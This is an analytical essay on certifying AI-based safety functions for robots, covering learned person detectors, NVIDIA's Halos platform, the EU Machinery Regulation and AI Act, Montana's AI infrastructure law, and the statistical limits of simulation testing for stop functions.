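A vision model that triggers the stop belongs to level A1. The argument for using one is that conventional sensors are crude. A light curtain can't distinguish a crate from a hand or detect anything outside its beams. A camera system could recognise a cleaner approaching from behind, or a worker who has collapsed near the arm. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one contributor suggests that a designer may someday have to justify not using AI if it would have prevented an accident.

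The argument against using a learned model as a safety component is that its failure rate is hard to establish. With conventional software, engineers can usually add and test a safety measure separately. ISO/IEC point out that this doesn't work for learned models, because new training data for one hazard can change how the model handles another. For example, adding thousands of images of workers in yellow vests might make a detector worse at recognising a worker who is kneeling. Models also often give wrong answers with high confidence, so engineers can't rely on low confidence scores to reveal errors.

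ISO/IEC recommend testing human detection on a large set of data, with a size based on the target failure rate and the desired statistical confidence. For a demanding target, the set becomes enormous. Suppose people enter the danger zone 20 times an hour, and the designer counts each missed person as a dangerous failure. To stay below 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, the upper limit of PL d, the detector may miss at most

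10⁻⁶ / 20 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

of the people who enter, or one in 20 million. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 60 million independent entries without a single miss. At one bench, that would take over 340 years. A company can collect the entries at many sites, but a thousand frames of the same person walking past are not a thousand independent tests. The result also holds only if the test data resemble the place where the detector will work.

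These difficulties matter less if the AI can only add stops and never override the light curtain. Even a detector that misses one person in a thousand could prevent most collisions on a machine that previously had no sensor for people. Mobile robots in open spaces often can't have a light curtain, so designers have to weigh AI detection against laser scanners and lower speeds, which is a harder choice.

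### The dual-computer safety agent

The prototype by Huang and colleagues uses a language model at the design stage and AI perception during operation. Two identical computer boards each detect people in camera images and decide independently whether the robot should run normally, slow down or stop. The boards also exchange regular signals and monitor each other's voltage.

Over 10,000 detection cycles in three workplace scenes, the average time from image to decision was 35 to 40 milliseconds, and the longest was 58. That is fast enough to be useful, although the longest time in a test is not a guaranteed upper limit. The researchers then introduced faults into the boards:

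| Fault | Time to detect it | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| A board stops sending its regular signal | 52 ms | 39.6 s |
| The AI processor hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| The supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 39.5 s |
| A sensor fails | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |

While a faulty board restarts, the other keeps working. A sensor fault takes two seconds to detect because the researchers set that delay to avoid false alarms. If both boards lost their images at once, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second could cover 3.2 metres before either reacted.

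Huang and colleagues don't report how often the detector misses a person, which is the most important figure for a safety function. They also tested more ambitious tasks on a separate workstation, scored so that 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.68 for recognising unusual objects and 0.75 for unusual behaviour, and on one set of objects the score was 0.45.

The prototype also illustrates how a requirement can be wrong. A language model extracted the variables for the safety distance from the standard, and the resulting formula is

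distance ≥ maximum relative speed × signal delay + 1.5 × braking distance

The formula allows for the person's movement during the signal delay but not while the robot brakes. If an arm moves at 1.5 metres per second and needs half a second to stop, and a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the formula gives 0.74 metres for a delay of 58 milliseconds. The arm and the person together cover 0.18 metres during the delay. While the arm brakes, it moves another 0.38 metres and the person another 0.80. These distances total 1.36 metres, so the arm would hit the person even if both boards worked perfectly. This example supports the researchers' statement that engineers must verify the language model's output.

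### Whether two copies count as two channels

Two boards with the same model count as two channels for hardware faults. If one board loses power, the other can still stop the robot. The researchers aim for this fault tolerance with Category 3, a structure in ISO 13849 in which no single fault disables the safety function.

Two copies of one model are closer to one channel than two when the model itself is the source of error. Suppose the model misses one person in a thousand. If two detectors with that miss rate made their errors independently, both would miss the same person only once in a million. Two copies of the model make the same error when they receive the same image, so the rate stays at one in a thousand. Even if two detectors shared only a tenth of their errors (β = 0.1), both would miss about one person in 10,000. For identical models, β is close to 1.

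ISO/IEC recommend combining redundancy with diversity, such as different development teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors. Different sensors are probably the most valuable of these. Two vision models from different companies may have learned from the same public images and may both fail in the dark, whereas a laser scanner doesn't need ambient light or training images. Huang and colleagues don't describe any differences between the models on their two boards.

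### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

The chipmaker NVIDIA launched a commercial platform for AI-based safety functions on 22 June 2026. Its first user was the humanoid robot maker Agility (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*). The hardware, IGX Thor, is an AI computer module whose chip includes a separate set of processors called a "safety island". The island has its own power rail and clocks, and the board has an additional safety microcontroller outside the chip. A software layer called Halos Core passes hardware errors to both the island and the microcontroller.

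NVIDIA also offers a free design for "outside-in" safety, which uses cameras in the building instead of on the robot. Its main example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors mistake cargo and walls for obstacles, and it slows to a crawl or stops. The remedy works as follows:

1. A vision model tracks workers and the forklift through several cameras.
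2. A second program checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data.
3. A third combines the detections from different cameras and discards any that arrive too late.
4. A simple program on the safety island mutes the forklift's own safety system if the forklift is inside the trailer and no workers are in the loading area. It switches the system back on if a worker enters or the images become unreliable.

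The last step can make the forklift much faster, but it also lets an AI remove a working safeguard. Even if the program on the safety island is very dependable, it may mute the safeguard because the vision model missed someone. The check for unusual images helps if steam covers a lens, but it helps less if the model misses a worker in an ordinary image. The design therefore needs strong evidence of how often the model misses workers, but NVIDIA's account includes no miss rate.

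NVIDIA uses several words for the status of the parts, and they don't all mean "certified":

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| IGX Thor chip, random hardware failures | "Compatible up to" SIL 2, and SIL 3 for the safety island |
| Halos Core | Certified to automotive safety standards, available for early access |
| Trailer-loading example | A safety concept that TÜV Rheinland has inspected |
| Robotics middleware | Available, but not yet for safety applications |
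| A customer's finished robot | Needs final certification by an outside agency |

NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* calls the operating system "safety-certified", and *Simplifying Safety in Robotics*, from its partner QNX, describes QNX's own operating system on IGX Thor as pre-certified up to SIL 3. Neither description covers a vision model's ability to detect people. A concept inspection checks a plan, which is much less than certifying a working forklift.

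NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory, accredited by the American body ANAB, that checks whether customers have integrated its products correctly. The customer takes the laboratory's report to an agency such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, which can save work because the agency doesn't need to assess the chip again. But a company with an interest in selling the platform then carries out part of the assessment, so the outside agency's independence is important. Agility is using the laboratory for its robot Digit, including the AI components, before final certification.

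### The state of TS 22440

Agencies still lack a settled set of requirements for certifying a person detector. ISO and IEC are developing TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469, to provide one. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. It is a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

The requirements in TS 22440 became an official project on 6 May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*. Designers will have to use them alongside existing safety standards. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, according to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* records that the examples had reached committee draft and that the voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026.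 At the launch of Halos in June, NVIDIA still described TS 22440 as "upcoming". The company says it convenes the project, so a supplier of AI safety hardware is helping to lead work on the rules for it.

Until ISO and IEC publish the specification, a manufacturer who wants to certify a person detector has to agree with the assessor on what evidence is enough, and two assessors may reach different conclusions about the same detector.

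## What European and American law requires

Standards such as TS 22440 are voluntary, but manufacturers must follow the law. The European Union's main law for machines is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. A company that builds a robot for use in its own factory has the same duties as one that sells robots.

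The regulation covers the arm on the packing bench, but not ordinary road vehicles, aircraft, or machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories. Its technical requirements are in Annex III, and most of them state a result and leave the means to the designer. If the designer follows a harmonised standard (a European standard officially listed for this purpose), the machine is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. If nobody can yet meet a requirement in full, the designer must come as close as the state of the art allows.

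### Control systems and learned behaviour

Under section 1.2.1 of Annex III, neither a fault in the control system nor an error in its logic may lead to a hazardous situation. A learned policy that controls a robot arm can hardly meet this rule by itself, because nobody can rule out that it will swing the arm dangerously. A light curtain and a safety relay can meet the rule by stopping the arm whatever the policy commands. The section doesn't mention separate hardware or channels, so it doesn't require an independent stop function, but adding one is probably the easiest way for an AI-controlled machine to comply.

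Under the section, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once it has received a stop command, and protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command". A vision model that can override the light curtain when it detects only a crate is hard to reconcile with these requirements, unless the designer can show that the model is dependable enough to be part of the safety function.

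The section also restricts learning. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A policy may learn to fill a crate faster, but it must not raise the arm's speed limit. The manufacturer can prevent this by storing the limit in a safety controller that the policy can't write to.

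Extra requirements apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". They must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct them at all times. Their software-based safety systems must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data available for a year.

The limit on task and movement space is the closest the law comes to requiring a refusal path. Safety-rated position limits in the drives can enforce the movement space, because joint angles are easy to measure. The task is harder to enforce, since the arm can pack a casting or throw it without leaving the same space. Mahler (2024) points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the law expects the manufacturer to design in the limits, but the user often decides what a robot does and where, and may change both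 from day to day. Mahler leaves the solution to future standards.

The section's last rule is that a failure of wireless control must not lead to a hazardous situation. The arm complies if its drives stop when it no longer receives messages. This design would not be enough for the early version of Digit that could fall when communication failed.

### The emergency stop

Section 1.2.4.3 requires at least one emergency stop device on most machines. It exempts portable hand-held or hand-guided machines and machines on which the device would not reduce the risk. The device must latch, and releasing it may allow the machine to be restarted but must not restart it.

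The emergency stop must also be "available and operational at all times, regardless of the operating mode". This comes close to requiring independence from the AI controller, because a button that is only an input to the AI computer is unavailable whenever that computer freezes. But the section doesn't require a second channel or a particular performance level, so designers have to take those requirements from standards and their risk assessment.

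An emergency stop must back up other safeguards, not replace them, so a manufacturer can't leave a fast arm unguarded and rely on a supervisor to press a button. If machines work together, their stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running, such as a conveyor that feeds castings to an arm that has stopped.

The device has to stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and may trigger protective movements where necessary, so a crane could lower its load or a humanoid could kneel. Other rules fit a walking robot badly. After a normal stop, section 1.2.4.1 requires the machine to cut the energy to its actuators, which would make the robot fall, yet section 1.3.1 requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over in use. Section 1.2.4.2 allows a monitored stop with the power on "for operational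 reasons", but it is unclear whether staying upright counts as one.

### Loss of power or network

Under section 1.2.6, the interruption, fluctuation or return of the power supply or network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. In particular, the machine must not start unexpectedly or drop anything it is holding. An arm that holds a casting with an electromagnet therefore needs a backup supply, or a gripper that stays closed without power. If the AI runs in a data centre, the local software has to discard old commands when the connection comes back.

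This requirement specifies only an outcome, so either a wired stop or a stop that works by detecting lost messages can satisfy it. If a walking robot falls when its battery fails, the manufacturer can probably comply only by keeping people out of its reach.

Mahler explains that the regulation also provides for a supervisor who can remotely stop or start autonomous mobile machines or move them to a safe state. Because section 1.2.6 applies to these machines too, the supervisor's stop command can't be the only protection against a hazard that continues when the network fails.

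### Tampering

Section 1.1.9 requires that connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, does not lead to a hazardous situation. If a manufacturer sells an arm with a port for a customer's AI computer, the manufacturer, and not only the customer, therefore has to consider the worst command that computer could send. In practice, this gives the manufacturer a strong reason to include a stop function that commands sent through the port can't affect, although the section doesn't prescribe one.

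The manufacturer must also identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them adequately against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not. If someone lengthens a watchdog time, for example, the machine should record the change. The record doesn't prevent an accident, and it is of little use if the AI computer can delete it. Under section 1.2.1, records of such changes and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years.

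In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Union limits these duties to proportionate measures that protect the machine's safety. Other laws cover cybersecurity more generally.

### Learned safety components and outside assessment

The legal term "safety component" covers more than certified components. It includes software that performs a safety function, if its maker sells it separately and its failure would endanger people. A software interlock can therefore legally be a safety component even if no one has established how often it fails.

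Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists products that need assessment by a notified body, an officially approved outside organisation. The list includes safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function, if their behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". It also includes machines with such systems built in, but the notified body has to assess only those systems. A machine doesn't need an outside assessment just because it contains a component that has already passed one.

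A learned policy that moves the arm behind an independent light curtain is not on the list, because it doesn't perform a safety function. A vision model that detects the packer and triggers the stop may be on it, depending on what "self-evolving" means. The regulation doesn't define the term, and most models in use have weights frozen after training.

On the narrow reading, only a model that keeps learning while in use is self-evolving. That is the more natural meaning of the words, and Mahler also treats the term as a kind of self-learning. Recital 55 supports this reading by exempting software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen model meets the first half of that description but fits the second less well, because nobody programmed its responses in the ordinary sense.

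Intertek (2025), a testing company that sells AI assessments, favours the broad reading, which includes frozen models. It argues that the unpredictability that concerns regulators comes from machine learning itself, whether or not the model keeps learning. Recital 54 gives some support to this view because it lists data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for outside assessment, and a frozen model can have all four.

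Under the narrow reading, the category would also cover almost no products. Section 1.2.1 already prohibits learned changes that could create a hazard, and ISO/IEC's TR 5469 does not accept learning during operation for AI inside a safety function, so few manufacturers would try to sell a safety component that keeps learning. The broad reading is more convincing for safety components, even if Intertek has a commercial interest in it, and a cautious manufacturer would plan for an outside assessment.

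The answer may make little difference for a person detector sold separately. Part B of Annex I lists all protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess these devices themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, reports that no harmonised standards for AI are available under the regulation yet. A learned detector would therefore probably need assessment by a notified body on either reading. The dispute matters more for detectors that machine builders develop and install themselves.

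It also matters for the limit on task and movement space, which uses almost the same phrase. On the narrow reading, that limit would not apply to an arm with a frozen policy, even though the policy could still move the arm somewhere it should not go.

### The AI Act and the change of July 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also requires a stop function. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This is less specific than the rule for emergency stops, because it doesn't require the button to latch or to back up other safeguards. It also concerns halting the AI system, and a robot arm may still be carrying out its last command after the policy controlling it has halted.

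Under the original AI Act, a learned safety component that needed outside assessment under machinery law would have had to meet both laws' requirements. On 27 July 2026, before the high-risk rules had started to apply, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the stop requirement, do not apply directly to products in Section B.

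The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's rules begin to apply to AI in other regulated products. They must reflect the Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until there are machinery standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply.

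The main argument for the change is that two overlapping laws create extra work for manufacturers without making machines safer. For example, Mahler notes that the AI Act requires manufacturers to keep event logs for at least six months, while the Machinery Regulation requires them to keep data on safety decisions for a year. EUROGIP adds that a manufacturer should no longer need one assessment for the AI component and another for the complete machine. But this may save little work. According to Mahler, the AI Act already let the assessment follow the machinery procedure, with the AI requirements added.

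The best argument against the change is in recital 37 of the same regulation, which describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", because it addresses risks such as unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness and attacks on AI systems. The regulation lets the Commission exempt products that stay in Section A from individual requirements where a product law gives equivalent protection. Lawmakers could have treated machinery the same way. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety body KAN, notes that the amendment on machinery came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

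If the Commission misses the August 2028 deadline, manufacturers will have no equivalent AI requirements to follow, because those in the AI Act no longer apply to machinery directly. It is also unclear how many AI systems the new rules will cover. Draft Commission guidelines challenge many companies' assumption that AI in products they assess themselves cannot be high-risk, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise manufacturers not to wait for standards before assessing the risks.

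The change matters little for stop functions, because the Machinery Regulation's rules on stopping are more demanding than the AI Act's. It could matter a good deal for learned person detectors, because the AI Act has requirements for training data and accuracy, and Annex III of the Machinery Regulation has no close counterpart until the Commission adds one.

### American workplace rules and the robot standard

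In the United States, no general machinery law requires a manufacturer to assess an industrial robot before selling it. Federal workplace law places the main duty on the employer. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has long had no rule specific to robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding, and on the employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. Under its rules for servicing machines, push buttons and other control circuits don't count as isolating a machine from its energy sources, so pressing an emergency stop does not normally make it lawful to climb into a machine and repair it.

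The technical detail comes from a voluntary standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), it contains the complete text of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, and replaces an American edition from 2012. A robot maker can therefore largely use the same design in Europe and the United States. A3, the automation industry's trade association, lists clearer functional safety requirements among the main improvements.

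Wiley Industry News' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* (2025) reports that the new edition adds cybersecurity requirements and replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". The new term is better because an arm that is harmless when carrying a sponge can be dangerous when carrying a knife.

An employer who ignores the standard takes a legal risk, because OSHA can use an industry standard as evidence that a hazard is recognised. But the standard covers only industrial robots, so it does not apply to an AI-controlled reactor.

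### Montana's law on critical infrastructure

Montana's governor signed a law on AI-controlled infrastructure on 16 April 2025. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still describes the bill as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". The enacted text, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), contains no such requirement. An amended draft, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), shows what legislators removed:

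| | Original bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the AI | The operator must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No requirement |
| Running without the AI | The operator must have a fallback, test it and review it every year | No requirement |
| Risk management policy | Must include the fallback | Must be "reasonable" and consider a recognised framework |
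| Examples of a "compelling government interest" | Ensuring that a facility can be shut down and returned to human control | Ensuring that a facility develops a risk management policy |

MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* also reports that an amendment removed the shutdown requirement. The one remaining paragraph is now in the state's code as Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025). The operator doesn't have to write the policy until "after deploying the system", and there is no deadline. One of the frameworks the operator may consider is "ISO/IEC 4200", probably a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. A plan prepared under federal requirements also meets the requirement.

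The duty applies only if the AI makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. The act doesn't define that term, and it exempts AI intended for a "narrow procedural task". An operator could argue that this exemption covers a model that only adjusts a valve.

The last row of the table may have the most lasting effect. The act allows state and local government to restrict the lawful use of computers only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as such an interest. The enacted law's list omits it but is not exhaustive, so a Montana city or agency that wanted to require an independent stop could still do so if it showed that safety justified the requirement.

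## What simulation can and cannot show

European law mostly states what a machine must achieve, so manufacturers need evidence that their stop functions achieve it. Much of that evidence can come from simulation, because engineers can simulate a million collisions between a robot arm and a worker without hurting anyone. A simulation can show that a design is wrong, but it can't by itself show that a real machine is safe, because it includes only the causes of failure that somebody put into it.

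### Kinds of simulation test

Simulation tests differ in how many real parts they include. The definitions in the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also work for the packing bench:

| Test | Real parts | Faults it can expose | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | None | A light curtain too close to the arm, a reset rule that lets the arm restart beside a person | Errors in the program code |
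| Software-in-the-loop | The safety program | A counter that overflows, a distance in the wrong unit | Delays and electrical faults in the safety controller |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The safety controller, running its final program | A program cycle that takes too long, a short circuit that the test pulses don't detect | Welded contactors, worn brakes, a dirty scanner |

(Engineers abbreviate software-in-the-loop to SIL, which has nothing to do with safety integrity levels.)

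The last Therac-25 accident shows why it matters whether a test includes the real program. A model of the design would have contained the rule "check the turntable before switching on the beam" and passed every test, but a counter error made the real program skip this check on every 256th pass. A software-in-the-loop test could have found the error, though a tester who simulated button presses at random moments would have needed about 770 of them for a 95% chance of hitting a pass that skipped the check.

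In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the simulator sends electrical signals to the real safety controller's inputs and reads its outputs. The tester can interrupt the simulated light curtain just after the controller has read its inputs, which postpones detection until the next cycle, and then measure the delay. The tester can also replace the learned policy with a program that sends the worst commands it can.

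The EU rules also define vehicle-in-the-loop tests, which put a real vehicle in a partly virtual environment. Similarly, a real robot arm could brake for a packer who exists only in the simulator. This would test the arm's brakes without endangering anyone, but it would not test the sensor that has to detect a real packer.

Replaying recorded sensor data to a command gate shows which commands the gate would have blocked, but not what would have happened next, because the recorded arm moves as it originally did whatever the gate decides. The EU rules call this open-loop testing. In closed-loop testing, the simulated machine responds to the gate's decisions, so the tester can find out whether blocking a command leaves the arm in a worse position.

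### What simulation does well

Simulation is the best way to test combinations of timing. The Siemens engineers cut the communication with their walking humanoid 12 times, but the result of a stop depends on where the robot's feet are when the message arrives. Testing every millisecond of a one-second stride at 20 walking speeds, with ten message delays, takes 200,000 stops. A real robot making one stop a minute would need 139 days of nonstop testing, and the falls would probably destroy it before the tests were finished.

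A tester can also inject faults that would be dangerous or expensive to create on a real machine. The simulated contactor can weld shut while the arm swings at full speed, or both encoders can indicate a standstill while the arm moves. The tester can easily combine two such faults.

Policies change often, so developers need regression tests, which repeat the same scenarios after every change to detect anything that got worse. Suppose the old policy triggers the command gate in 20 of 10,000 simulated shifts, and the retrained policy in 80. The gate still works, but the retrained policy may trigger it four times as often in operation. Developers should also keep some scenarios out of training, or the policy may improve only on the ones used to train it.

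A search program can look for failures more efficiently than random testing. It might vary the packer's path, the lighting and the weight of the casting, and keep any change that brings the arm closer to the packer. But the failures it finds don't directly give a failure rate, because the search is designed to pick unusual situations. Finding no failure is also weak evidence of safety if the search misses some kinds of situation.

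These tests should cover the complete system. Zheng and colleagues warn that strong benchmark results for a single model do not show that the system around it behaves correctly or fails safely. A simulated packing bench therefore needs to include the network delays, the command gate and the drives as well as the policy.

### How many tests a low failure rate requires

If a stop function fails with probability p in each independent test, the probability of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the one for which

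(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 stops without a failure, a tester can claim that fewer than one stop in 1,000 fails. The same rule works for hours of operation:

| Dangerous failure rate to demonstrate | Hours without a failure | On one machine | On 10,000 simulated machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁵ per hour | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 30 hours |
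| Below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the limit for PL d | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 years | 12.5 days |
| Below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit for PL e | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 125 days |
| Below 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years | 34 years |

The figures in the last column are for a simulation that runs at the speed of the real machine. If it runs ten times as fast, the 125 days become 12.5.

A single failure raises the number of hours needed by more than half, from 3 × 10⁷ to about 4.7 × 10⁷. If the developers then correct the program, the count strictly speaking has to start again, because the correction may have introduced a new error. It also has to start again each time a learned policy is retrained. The count for an independent safety function can continue if the function stays unchanged and the new policy doesn't create situations that the old tests left out.

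### The original statements of the limit

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing can prove little about very reliable software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose maximum allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

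Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined several ways around the problem, including testing faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that normally receives one input a month needs only 16 days of testing, but one that receives ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years. They considered the slow systems irrelevant to real-time control.

Slow systems are relevant to stop functions, however, because a safety controller reads its inputs many times a second but has to act only when a demand occurs. A tester can simulate one demand after another and skip the hours between them, but may miss faults that arise in those hours. For example, a 32-bit counter of milliseconds returns to zero after 49.7 days, and a test that restarts the program before each demand never runs that long.

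Another way is to find and correct errors until few are left, then extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last error that had to be corrected would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

A third idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, test each to a moderate level, and multiply the failure rates. This works only if the versions fail independently. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program each ran a million test cases, and they failed together much more often than independent versions would. Butler and Finelli add that tests can disprove independence for unreliable programs but can't establish it for very reliable ones, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

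Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what the observer believed beforehand. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. Only strong prior evidence can justify more confidence, and Littlewood and Strigini found that good development methods and experience with similar products rarely provide enough.

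Both calculations require each kind of test case to occur as often in testing as in real use. Mathematical proof avoids this requirement because it can cover every possible input. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, so it may not hold for the real machine if that description is wrong.

Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They argued that the main doubts about such tests concern the test harness, which runs them, and the oracle, which decides whether each result is correct. If the oracle for the packing bench checks only whether the arm touches the packer, it will pass a test in which the arm throws a casting at him.

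Littlewood and Strigini also objected to two uses of their work. Some readers had taken it to set a universal limit of about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, but they replied that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Others argued that regulators are right to certify software for following good practice, because nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini answered that there is little hard evidence of how well those practices work.

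According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at SIL 4, while another recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

The limit matters much less for simple logic. The stop formula for the packing bench has four conditions, so a tester can try all 16 combinations. The program's timers and memory of past events add more cases, but the total is still tiny compared with the number of possible camera images. This is a strong practical argument for keeping learned models out of the stop path.

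### What the simulator leaves out

The 125 days on 10,000 simulated machines show that the simulated failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. The real rate has two parts:

real rate = rate of failures that the simulator can reproduce + rate of failures that it leaves out

Even if the simulator models everything it covers perfectly, more simulation reduces uncertainty only about failures from the causes it covers. Suppose that causes outside the simulator lead to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. The real machine then fails dangerously about once in 11 years of running, even though the failure rate estimated from simulation is less than once in 1,100 years.

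Testers can add some of the missing causes, but the simulator still can't tell them how often those causes occur:

| Cause | What a simulation can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Welded contacts | The second contactor still stops the arm | How often the contacts weld |
| Worn brakes | How far the arm travels with 70% of the braking force | How worn the brakes on a particular arm are |
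| Radio interference | The machine stops when messages cease | How often forklifts block the signal in a particular factory |
| Unexpected human behaviour | The arm stops for someone who walks in at 1.6 metres per second | Whether someone will climb over the bench to change a lamp |

ISO/IEC accordingly discuss virtual testing, physical testing and random hardware failures under separate headings in TR 5469.

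The simulated accident rate depends on the mix of scenarios. If cleaners approach a robot arm from behind in one real shift out of 100, but in only one simulated shift out of 10,000, the simulation understates accidents from this cause by a factor of 100. Correcting the mix requires observing real shifts.

A simulator can also contain the same mistake as the machine it tests. If the designers underestimate the arm's reach and use that figure both to position the light curtain and to simulate the arm, the curtain will pass every simulated test. Someone outside the design team should therefore measure the real arm. Even careful models leave out effects that matter. The X-62A, for example, exceeded the load limits in flight because the filter's designers had assumed that the aircraft would not overshoot its commands.

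### Simulated and real robots compared

Several research groups have run the same learned policies in simulation and on real robots to measure the gap between the two. *SimFoundry* (2026), *DREAM* (2026), *WorldComposer* (2026) and *X2Real* (2026) use simulated copies or variants of real scenes. In *RoboWorld* (2026) and *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), the simulator is a learned model that predicts what the robot's cameras will show next.

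Most of these papers report the Pearson correlation, r, between real and simulated success rates. It is 1 if the rates lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

| Source | What it compares | Correlation | Simulated success compared with real |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SimFoundry* | Three policies on each of two tasks | 0.88 and 0.92 | 32 to 66 points lower |
| *DREAM* | Three policies on two tasks | Order of the policies preserved | 7 to 14 points lower, with one exception |
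| *WorldComposer* | Four policies on three tasks | 0.91 | Close |
| *X2Real* | One policy on many tasks | 0.96, or 0.74 with precision tasks | 0% instead of 70% on one task |
| *RoboWorld* | Eight policies | 0.989 | Ranking closely matches |
| *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* | Several policies on four tasks, 20 starting positions each | Strong | Slightly higher |

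The simulators were generally good at ranking policies but much worse at predicting how often a policy succeeds. In the dish-stacking task in *SimFoundry*, two policies succeeded every time on the real robot but only 34% and 64% of the time in simulation. A third succeeded 40% of the time on the real robot and never in simulation. The correlation between real and simulated success rates is still 0.88, because the weakest policy came last in both.

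With only three policies, a correlation of 0.88 is also weak evidence. Three unrelated pairs of normally distributed numbers would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in six. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds that Pearson correlation can be unstable when policies have similar real success rates, and that rank-based measures are better for choosing between policies. One such measure, mean maximum rank violation, accounts for how much the real performance of two wrongly ordered policies differs. It is zero if the simulator never puts two policies in the wrong order.

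The correlation in *RoboWorld* rose with the number of trials. Testing all eight policies took only 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so a development team could repeat the tests after every retraining. But more trials don't correct a simulator that gets the physics wrong. *X2Real* attributes its remaining gap to the simulator, the controller or image rendering, and the gap was largest in precision tasks, where small errors matter most.

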